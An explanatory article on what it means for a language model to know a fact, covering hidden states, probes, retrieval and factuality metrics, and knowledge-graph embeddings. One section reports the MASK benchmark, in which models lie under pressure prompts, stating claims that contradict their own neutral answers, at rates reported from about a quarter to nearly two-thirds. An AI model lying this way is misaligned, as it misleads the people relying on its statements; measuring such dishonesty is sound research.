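# Factual knowledge in the hidden representations and in the outputs of language models

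## What does it mean to say that a language model knows a fact?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built around such models. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the program predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. Much of that writing states facts, and a program that predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is" has clearly learned something from it. People commonly say that such a model knows the capital of France, but this can mean several different things, and one can be true without the others. For example, the numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer can encode the correct fact even when the answer is false.

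### From the question to the answer

Take the question "What is the capital of France?". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the older GPT models). It looks up a vector for each token, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the work of one layer as

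x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

Here x_i^ℓ is the vector for token i after layer ℓ, called a hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector it receives. The term a comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions, so it can carry information about "France" to the end of the question. The term m comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. There is one hidden state per token per layer, so a seven-token question produces 336 hidden states in a 48-layer model.

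After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state h at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 9 for Paris, 6 for Lyon and 5 for London. The probabilities would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. (Many models rescale h first, and some add a constant to each score, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A decoding rule then chooses the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, "Lyon" would appear about once in twenty tries. The program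 adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

One can also multiply the hidden state at an earlier layer by W to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, did this with a prompt that gave Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In GPT-2 Medium, the top token was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" one layer later. They then took the vector that the MLP had added at that step and put it into an unrelated run on nonsense text, where it changed the top token from "China" to "Beijing". Across a set of countries, the right capital became the top token only 21.3% of the time, though its average rank improved from about tenth to third.

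Researchers do not fully agree on where in the model the country is converted to its capital. Geva and colleagues argue that the early MLPs add many associations to the last token of the subject, before the model has determined which one answers the question. When they multiplied a hidden state for "Joe Montana" by the output matrix, the top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "Football". Attention in the upper layers then selects the attribute that answers the question. Merullo and colleagues place the decisive step in a later MLP, at the position where the answer will appear. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) reports elements of both accounts in GPT-2 Small, where one attention component carried the country's name forward and had already partly converted it to the capital. The balance between attention and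 MLPs also varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-style models.

### Stored, present and stated

"The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" can mean that the fact is stored in the weights, that it is present in the hidden states while the model answers, or that it appears in the text of the answer. The weights are the same before and after the question, while the hidden states exist only while the model runs. A model writing a recipe still has the capital of France stored in its weights, but we would not expect to find it in the hidden states.

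A model's statements are the easiest to check, since one can ask a question and grade the reply. But a single reply is weak evidence. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that a different phrasing or decoding rule can change the reply, and that a model may give an incorrect answer while assigning a correct one higher probability. Sampling many replies, or comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers directly, is more reliable.

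To find out whether information is present in a model, one has to examine its hidden states, either by applying W early or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. Both methods show that information is readable, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tested the difference with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?". They compared the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct at the end of two questions about different countries, removed the part of the difference that tracked the continents, and used the rest as a direction marking which country the question was about. Then they pushed the hidden state along that direction to the other country's side, and compared the effect with that of random pushes of equal length. In the early layers the country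 was readable, but pushing had no detectable effect on the answer. The effect appeared in later layers, while information about the continent was still forming. In a related test with two countries in one prompt, a Llama model showed no sustained range of layers with such an effect, so this pattern may not be general. Still, showing that information matters to the answer requires changing that information and checking the effect on the answer.

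Storage is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can read the weights as text. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture of how an MLP might store a fact. At the token "Jordan", one matrix detects a combination of features, and a second matrix then adds directions that represent "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In this picture, the fact is stored as the pairing between what the first matrix detects and what the second adds.

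*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) searched for small sets of components whose removal would make a model fail on one fact in one question format and affect little else. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removal cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, fell by at most 8%. This is good evidence that the components are necessary, but weaker evidence that they store the fact, since a component may only lie on the route by which the model reaches it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B usually need several layers, often not adjacent, to get from a name to an attribute, and that for most facts at least one other set of layers can do the same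 job. A part whose removal changes nothing may therefore still have held information about the fact, because the model can use other layers instead.

A model's behaviour can also be evidence that it stores a fact, if the test gives the model enough help. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give a model the Wikipedia passage in which a fact appears, cut off just before the answer, and either let it finish the sentence or ask about the fact directly. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either prompt are correct. This test works on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. A model could pass by guessing from context, so they selected facts that are hard to guess.

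### Facts as triples, and models as knowledge bases

Testing thousands of facts requires a uniform way to write them down. Researchers usually use triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A knowledge graph is a database of triples, in which the subjects and objects are the points of a network and the relations are the labelled links between them. Wikidata, the public database that supports Wikipedia, is a large example. A query for the object of (France, capital, ?) returns what somebody entered there, regardless of what led to the query.

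In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed treating language models in the same way. They converted triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the missing object. Much of the attraction was that such a model would need no hand-designed schema or human annotation. Their best model, BERT-large, had 340 million parameters and had to rank the right word above some 21,000 others. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, it put the right object first 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracted triples from sentences known to contain the facts, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%.

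A baseline that always gives the most common object for the relation scored 22.0%, so a good part of BERT's result could come from learning which answers are common. This would not explain its result on one-to-one relations such as capitals, where BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline scored less than 2%.

The definition is also stricter in one way than it looks. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome first, although Florence, the correct answer, had the same log probability to one decimal place. By the definition, the model does not know this fact, yet it would be odd to say it has no information about it. Across the Wikidata facts, the correct object was among the top ten predictions around 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound, because another wording of the sentence might have produced better results.

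Later tests showed that adding text to a prompt could also lower the scores. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes putting a misleading word before sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this work, BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations. In a database, by contrast, irrelevant text before a query would not change the stored entry.

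The same doubt applies to models newer and larger than BERT. Elhelo and colleagues reasoned that if a model stored each fact in one place, then once it could give the fact in one format, it should be able to give it in every other format it could handle. They tested OLMo-3-7B at 105 checkpoints during its training and found that this prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases. Some failures may reflect weak skill with the format, because the study counted the model as able to handle a format if it answered reliably on only a quarter of the facts. Even so, together with the removal experiments, the result is strong evidence against the idea that a model stores each fact in a single entry and uses it to answer every question about that fact.

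Some philosophers would require more than correct answers before crediting a model with knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five definitions from epistemology to language models. One requires a system to accept what follows from a belief and to hold no belief that contradicts it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct affirmed that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but denied that mammals lay eggs. By that definition, it did not know that platypuses are mammals, although it had affirmed this. The paper also reports a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, in which 54% of the philosophers and 31% of the computer scientists answered that language models do not currently know anything. The words "stored", "present" and "stated" avoid this disagreement because each names something that experiments can provide evidence about.

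They also let us ask two questions plainly. Does changing a model's hidden states, for instance by training them until their similarities follow the links of a knowledge graph, also change the model's statements? And why might a model's answer leave out a fact that is present in its hidden states?

### Where a false answer comes from

Suppose that a model incorrectly replies "Lyon". Neither the reply alone nor an accuracy score shows what went wrong.

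The model may not know the fact, meaning that training left no usable trace of it in the weights. This is most likely for small models and obscure subjects. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that, in a test on scholarly references, a curve based on model size and on how often a topic appears in the training data accounts for about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models. Rearranging the hidden states can't recover a fact that the model never learned. The remedy is a larger model, more training data on the subject, or a document in the prompt that contains the answer.

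A model may also store a fact in its weights but fail to recall it when asked a particular question. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. They estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts in their test but cannot reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. More pretraining data would do little to help models recall such facts. Calderon and colleagues instead suggest further training after pretraining and letting the model reason before it answers.

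The remaining possibility is that the model recalls the fact but does not use it. The hidden states at some layer favour "Paris", but another token overtakes it by the end. Competition between components inside the model can cause this. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes prompts that assert that London is the capital of Poland and then ask for the capital. Some attention components push towards London and others towards the memorised Warsaw. Whether "London" is an error here depends on whether the user wanted the model to believe the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reports a search for such components in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. Lv and colleagues found a more general effect. In every model they examined, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 7B, the final layer lowered the score of the correct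 answer, though not necessarily enough to change which token scored highest. It makes sense to intervene late against failures of this kind, by altering the hidden states while the model runs or by changing how it chooses its tokens.

The distinction between ignorance and failed recall is not so clear. If Elhelo and colleagues are right that a model stores the same fact separately for different question formats, then a model that completes "The capital of France is" but fails the multiple-choice version may not have the fact stored for multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues, however, would count that fact as encoded.

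## How are retrieval accuracy and truthful generation measured?

Researchers measure hidden states and answers separately, and a model can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Suppose we ask a model for the capitals of five countries and grade its answers. For each country, we also use the model's hidden states to rank a list of cities from the closest match to the most distant, and record the correct city's rank.

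| Country | Rank of the right city | Model's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | Paris | correct |
| Australia | 2 | Canberra | correct |
| Canada | 1 | Toronto | incorrect |
| Kazakhstan | 5 | "I don't know" | not attempted |
| Turkey | 3 | Istanbul | incorrect |

The right city came first for two countries, and the model gave the right answer for two, but France was the only country for which both happened.

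### Ranking candidates by similarity

To sort the cities, we need one vector for the question and one for each city. A common way to get them is to run the model on a short text such as "France, capital" and keep the last token's hidden state at the last layer, then do the same with the name or a description of each city. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors q and e is the cosine of the angle between them:

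cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sorting the candidates by this number gives the right entity a rank r. Three averages over N questions are in common use:

mean rank = (1/N) Σ r_i

mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

Hits@k = the share of questions for which r_i ≤ k

In the example, the mean rank is 12/5 = 2.4. Hits@1 is 0.4, because two of the five ranks are 1, and Hits@3 is 0.8. The MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1 + 1/5 + 1/3)/5 = 0.607. "Retrieval accuracy" usually refers to Hits@k or MRR.

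One correct answer ranked very low can dominate the mean rank. If the capital of Kazakhstan had ranked 500th, the mean rank would have risen from 2.4 to 101.4, while the MRR would have fallen only to 0.567 and Hits@3 would have stayed the same. The MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Moving an answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to its reciprocal rank, while moving it from tenth to fifth adds 0.1.

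These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the length of the candidate list. A random ordering of ten candidates has an expected Hits@3 of 0.3 and an expected MRR of 0.29. With 1,000 candidates, these fall to 0.003 and about 0.007. The choice of candidates also matters, since Ottawa is easier to pick out from a list of French cities than from a list of Canadian ones. Some relations also have several correct objects. France borders both Spain and Belgium, so a ranking that puts Belgium first and Spain second is correct. Evaluations usually remove the other known correct answers before computing each rank, but they can't remove answers that are missing from the knowledge graph.

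### Training a probe

A ranking shows whether the right entity lies close to the question. With a probe, researchers can look for any property that they can label, such as whether an answer is correct. The standard linear probe is a logistic regression on a hidden state h:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. If w · h + b is 1.5, then p is 0.82.

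Training starts from a set of questions and answers that somebody has already graded, with y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for an incorrect one. The researchers run the language model on each question and answer and save the hidden state at one layer, often at the last token of the answer. They then adjust w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

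Each step on a single example changes w by a small multiple of (y − p)h. This moves w towards the hidden state of a correct answer or away from that of an incorrect one, and the change is larger when p is further from y. The weights of the language model stay fixed. Researchers usually train a probe for each layer and use a separate set of questions to choose among the probes.

The final test has to use questions that were not used in any earlier step. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost any set of up to 4,097 labelled examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain anything of interest.

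One could score a probe by its accuracy, calling every answer with p above 0.5 correct. This depends on the threshold, and a probe may order the answers well while placing them all above 0.5. The usual alternative is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

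AUROC = (1 / (n₊ n₋)) Σ_i Σ_j [1(s_i > s_j) + ½ · 1(s_i = s_j)]

In this formula, i runs over the n₊ correct answers and j over the n₋ incorrect ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three correct answers and 0.6 and 0.2 to two incorrect ones. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, although accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.6.

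A probe can also get a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. For example, a probe might give 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. If the two kinds of question are equally common, and the model gets 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, the AUROC is 0.80. Yet this probe would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score as answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure called K, which compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. Even then, researchers dispute whether a successful probe has detected knowledge of the fact or only something correlated with it.

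### Grading short answers

The simplest way to grade a written answer is exact match, which checks whether the answer is the same string as the reference, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it marks "Paris, France" as wrong when the reference is "Paris". A looser rule that searches for the reference anywhere in the answer would accept "It is not Paris". Most current tests therefore use a second language model as the grader.

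SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, introduced a format that later benchmarks followed. It has 4,326 questions with short answers, and a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions for an updated version of the grader, which include a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. A response that names Malia and Sasha is correct even if the model adds that it would have to double-check. A response that lists Malia, Sasha and Susan is incorrect, and one that names Malia but admits uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted.

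Three statistics follow from these grades. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions, they are

accuracy = c / n

accuracy on attempted questions = c / (c + i)

F1 = the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2c / (n + c + i)

In the five-country test, accuracy is 2/5 = 0.4, accuracy on attempted questions is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 4/9 = 0.44.

Haas and colleagues found that the original questions were repetitive and sometimes had wrong reference answers. For instance, 119 were about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. One model had answered that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, when the reference answer was 8,282. The old grader marked this incorrect, but the new one accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365.

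On the new set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 55.3% and Claude Opus 4 had 19.2%. But Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, close to Gemini's 55.9% on the questions it attempted. The gap in accuracy therefore comes largely from how often each model answered. Claude's likely score on the remaining questions is hard to estimate, because a model that abstains sensibly will skip the questions on which it would do worst.

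The choice of metric also affects which model ranks higher on FACTS Parametric, a newer test described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). The test contains 2,104 questions that reflect what users look up, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, and human checkers confirmed that Wikipedia supports every answer. OpenAI's o3 had higher overall accuracy than GPT-5, 57.0% to 55.7%. GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3, and had higher accuracy on the questions it attempted, 64.3% to 58.2%, as well as a higher F1 score.

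Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed, and Haas and colleagues favoured questions that leading models got wrong. This keeps the tests difficult enough to separate strong models, but the scores don't estimate what share of all facts a model knows, and 55% on one test can't be compared with 55% on the other.

### Counting wrong answers against abstentions

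If accuracy is the only score, a model should always guess, because an abstention never counts as correct. F1 also rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. One more guess raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. For example, a model with an F1 of 0.5 gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right.

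A direct penalty is stronger. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t/(1 + t). With t = 1 this is 50%, and with t = 3 it is 75%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use t = 1. Their test, which they built at the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its main score is

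Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where p counts partly correct answers and a counts abstentions. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, with 24.8 as the reference. "25" is partly correct and costs nothing, while "28.0" is incorrect and costs a point. The authors also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. For the five countries, the index is 0 and the hallucination rate is 2/3.

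When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the highest index, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

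The leading models now score much higher. In standings that include models released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. (The company now labels the test version 1.1, so these scores may not be strictly comparable with those from 2025.) Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%, which together with its index score means that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. The rankings on the two measures differed more earlier in 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on accuracy, with 57%, but third on the index, with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26.

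The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, because a model can have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate in the latest standings, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters and is unlikely to know most of the answers. It must have abstained or given partly correct answers on nearly all the questions it did not get right.

Whether a model should abstain from a question depends on whether it could have answered it. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore reports separate scores for questions that a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on all the questions where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have, and correctly answered 41% of those it should have answered. A combined score could rate the two models similarly,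 although Qwen3-8B would need to abstain less and Llama-3-8B more.

### Truthful and informative answers

Truthfulness is a looser requirement than accuracy. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. "No comment" is therefore truthful, and so is a true remark that does not answer the question. By this definition, the five-country model scores 0.6 because it gives two right answers and abstains once. A model that always said "No comment" would score 1, so *TruthfulQA* also measures whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises.

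TruthfulQA has 817 questions that target popular misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin et al. drafted questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3, and dropped those that it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they then added 380 similar ones without testing them on the model. The standard is literal truth, so the claim that Libras are friendly counts as false.

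The two scores can differ widely. The best model of 2021, a version of GPT-3 whose prompt encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so more than half of its truthful answers were uninformative. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

There is also a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. One computes the probability that the model assigns to each of several true and false reference answers, and the score for a question is

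Σ P(true answers) / [Σ P(true answers) + Σ P(false answers)]

This measures outputs too, but it leaves out abstention and depends on which reference answers somebody wrote down.

In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative description of a mirror. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes. Even larger models have since reversed the trend, and Haas and colleagues consider TruthfulQA too easy to distinguish between the leading models. It is still useful for its definitions and for comparing older or smaller models before and after a change.

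### Honesty and accuracy

A model may give a false answer because it holds a false belief, or it may have the right answer available and state something else. TruthfulQA does not distinguish these cases. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates them by asking the model about the same fact under different conditions.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known truth value, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as drafting material for a client. In separate conversations, the model gets the question three times in neutral form, and for yes-or-no propositions it also gets two indirect questions. A second language model extracts the position taken in each response. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's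 belief B. The statement made under pressure is S, and the truth is T. Then

the model is accurate if B = T

the model lies if S ≠ B

honesty score = 1 − P(lie)

A model that says the rate is above 5% in neutral conditions but below 5% under pressure is accurate but dishonest. A model that says "below 5%" in both conditions is inaccurate but honest. Oddly, the definition counts the true answer, "above 5%", as a lie if the model gives it under pressure but says "below 5%" in neutral conditions.

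Among models from early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60), which is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. The honesty score can overstate how often a model is openly honest, because it gives full credit for evading the question or having no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% (100% minus its rate of lying), but no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

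Some of the examples in MASK don't test knowledge held in the weights. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of pressure prompt, and in one of them the system prompt supplies the relevant facts. More importantly, the "belief" in MASK is taken from the model's own answers to neutral prompts. If a fact is present in the hidden states but missing from those answers, Ren and colleagues would record a false belief or no belief. So although their method can distinguish pressure from ignorance, it can't show whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it.

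### Why the measures disagree

In the five-country test, the correct city for Canada ranked first, but the model answered "Toronto". This could happen in several ways without a scoring error.

In the retrieval test, Ottawa only had to rank above the other cities on a supplied list, and the model could not abstain or name a city that was not on the list. A shorter list can therefore raise retrieval accuracy without any change in the model. When the model writes an answer, it must instead choose each token from its entire vocabulary.

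The two scores also come from different calculations. The similarity score compares the question's vector with each city's vector, while the model chooses its next token by multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding matrix. Suppose the hidden state, which is also the question's vector, is (3, 4), and the city vectors are (3, 4) for Ottawa and (4, 3) for Toronto. The cosines are 1 and 0.96, so Ottawa ranks first. But if the rows of the unembedding matrix are (1, 1) for Ottawa and (0, 2) for Toronto, the logits are 7 and 8, and the model gives Toronto a probability of 0.73. The two rankings can therefore differ, though training may bring them closer together.

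Similarity may also reflect how related two texts are rather than whether they are true. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) studies sentence encoders, separate models that turn a text into one vector. Their training gives related texts similar vectors, and "Sydney" is as closely related to a question about Australia's capital as "Canberra" is. Marín predicts that the angles between such vectors can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same vocabulary and form, but offers this as a working hypothesis without a general proof. The hypothesis may not hold for hidden states trained on the factual relation itself.

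The two measures can also disagree because they use different prompts. The vector for the ranking may come from a bare "Canada, capital", while the output test uses a full question with an instruction to abstain when unsure. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model that can give a fact in one format may fail to give it in another, even if it can handle both formats. Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone significantly affected how truthful GPT-3 was.

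Retrieval metrics also give partial credit. Canberra's second place scores half a point towards the MRR and a full hit at k = 3, whereas a written answer naming the second-best city would get nothing. Training could therefore raise the MRR considerably by moving many correct entities from tenth place to second, without correcting any generated answers.

Finally, the tests may concern different facts. A knowledge graph of capitals and birthplaces contains little about the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, such as those about cracking knuckles or breaking mirrors, so training on it could improve a model's recall of those triples and leave its TruthfulQA score unchanged. A model can also gain on TruthfulQA without learning any facts if it learns to answer "I don't know" more often. Finding out whether a change in the hidden states has affected the answers requires testing the same facts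 at both levels and reporting abstentions separately.

Even methods with the same purpose can disagree. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to decide whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. They are to check the probability of the answer, ask the model for its confidence, train a classifier on hidden states, ask the model whether its answer was right, ask it whether it needs more information, and add "none of the above" to the options. Each method either accepts a question, meaning that the model knows the answer, or rejects it.

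Zhao and colleagues computed how often two methods gave the same verdict when applied to the same model and questions. With Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the hidden-state classifier and the request for more information agreed on 7% of questions, whereas two coin tosses would agree about 50% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the methods' very different rejection rates. They also found that the usual procedure for choosing a cut-off sometimes gave extreme values such as 0.98 or 0.01, which they replaced with 0.5. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of cut-offs, since two methods could rank the questions by certainty in much the same way and still give opposite verdicts on nearly all of them.

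The methods were also inconsistent when the answer options were shuffled, which does not change what a question means. The study measured consistency by dividing the number of questions a method accepted both times by the number it accepted at least once, doing the same for rejected questions, and taking the harmonic mean of the two ratios. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, this ranged from 0.27 to 0.79 across six methods and three models, where 1 would be perfect consistency. The study attributes the inconsistency to the methods, on the grounds that shuffling can't change what a model knows. But the model's own answers also changed. Among questions that a method accepted both times, Mistral-7B gave the same answer to only 53–73%. A method that judges whether a particular answer is right should change its verdict when the answer changes.

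Average scores hid most of this inconsistency. The method that asks Mistral-7B whether its answer was right had an F1 of 0.50 at detecting knowledge gaps on MMLU, with both original and altered prompts. When the options were shuffled, however, the overlap between its verdicts was only 0.46, so it reached the same score by picking out different questions. The study used only multiple-choice questions, and agreement between methods might be higher or lower when the model answers in its own words.

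## How are hidden representations trained to match a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph consists of triples, each of which links two entities by a relation. To train hidden states, which are vectors, to match the graph, researchers need a rule that turns each triple into a condition on vectors. Most such rules require two vectors to be closer together for a true triple than for a false one.

### TransE and the first combined models

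Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced one of the simplest rules in 2013. Their method, TransE, reads no text. It learns one vector for each entity and one for each relation, and a triple fits well if the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands near the object's vector. This literature usually calls the subject the head (h) and the object the tail (t), so the score of a triple with relation r is

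d(h + r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖

A lower score means a better fit. Suppose France is (0.6, 0.8), "capital" is (0.2, −0.2) and Paris is (0.8, 0.6). Then France plus "capital" equals Paris, while Lyon, at (1, 0), is 0.63 away from that sum.

Training compares each true triple with a corrupted one, in which a random entity replaces the head or the tail:

L = Σ [γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′)]₊

The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a pair stops contributing to the loss once the corrupted triple fits worse than the true one by at least the margin γ. With γ = 1, Paris and Lyon still contribute 1 + 0 − 0.63 = 0.37, so the next training step would move Lyon further away. Bordes and colleagues keep every entity vector at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the loss just by making the vectors longer.

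The rule works less well when a relation has several correct tails. France borders Spain and Belgium, so TransE has to put the vectors for both of these neighbors near the same point, even though the two countries differ in other ways.

In 2019, several groups tried to combine vectors like these with BERT. BERT is a masked language model, which means that its developers hid some of the words in each sentence and trained it to fill the gaps from the words on both sides. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, started from a difficulty with sentences such as "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind in 1962". A model that doesn't know that "Blowin' in the Wind" is a song will struggle to classify Dylan as a songwriter. They therefore trained TransE on about 24 million triples from Wikidata, matched the names in Wikipedia's text to Wikidata entities, and gave BERT the vector of each entity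 at the first token of its name. If w is the token's hidden state and e is the entity's vector, a fusion layer computes

h = g(W_t w + W_e e + b)

where g is a nonlinear function and the matrices W_t and W_e are learned. From h, the layer then produces a new token vector and a new entity vector for the next layer.

Zhang and colleagues added a training task to make the model use the entity vectors. In 15% of cases they removed the match between a name and its entity, and in 5% they substituted a random entity. The model had to pick the right entity from those in the sentence. They added the loss on this task to BERT's usual losses and kept the TransE vectors fixed.

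KnowBERT, the model in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (2019), also inserts entity vectors, but it chooses among possible entities inside the network. At one layer of BERT, an entity linker scores the candidates for each name, such as the cities in France and Texas for "Paris". It averages the candidates' vectors according to their scores and adds the result to the representation of the name. The other words in the sentence then receive this information through attention. The survey *Neural Entity Linking* (2020) describes KnowBERT's training loss as the sum of BERT's two usual losses and a loss for choosing the right entity.

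*KEPLER* (2019) instead trains one model on a graph loss and BERT's gap-filling task at the same time, so that facts and language share the same vector space. KaLM, described below, does something similar with a model that generates text.

Zhang and colleagues tested ERNIE by training it further to classify entities and the relations between them, and it did significantly better than BERT. This shows that ERNIE's hidden states were more useful to a classifier, but not that its outputs would be more factually accurate.

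### Encoding both halves of a triple

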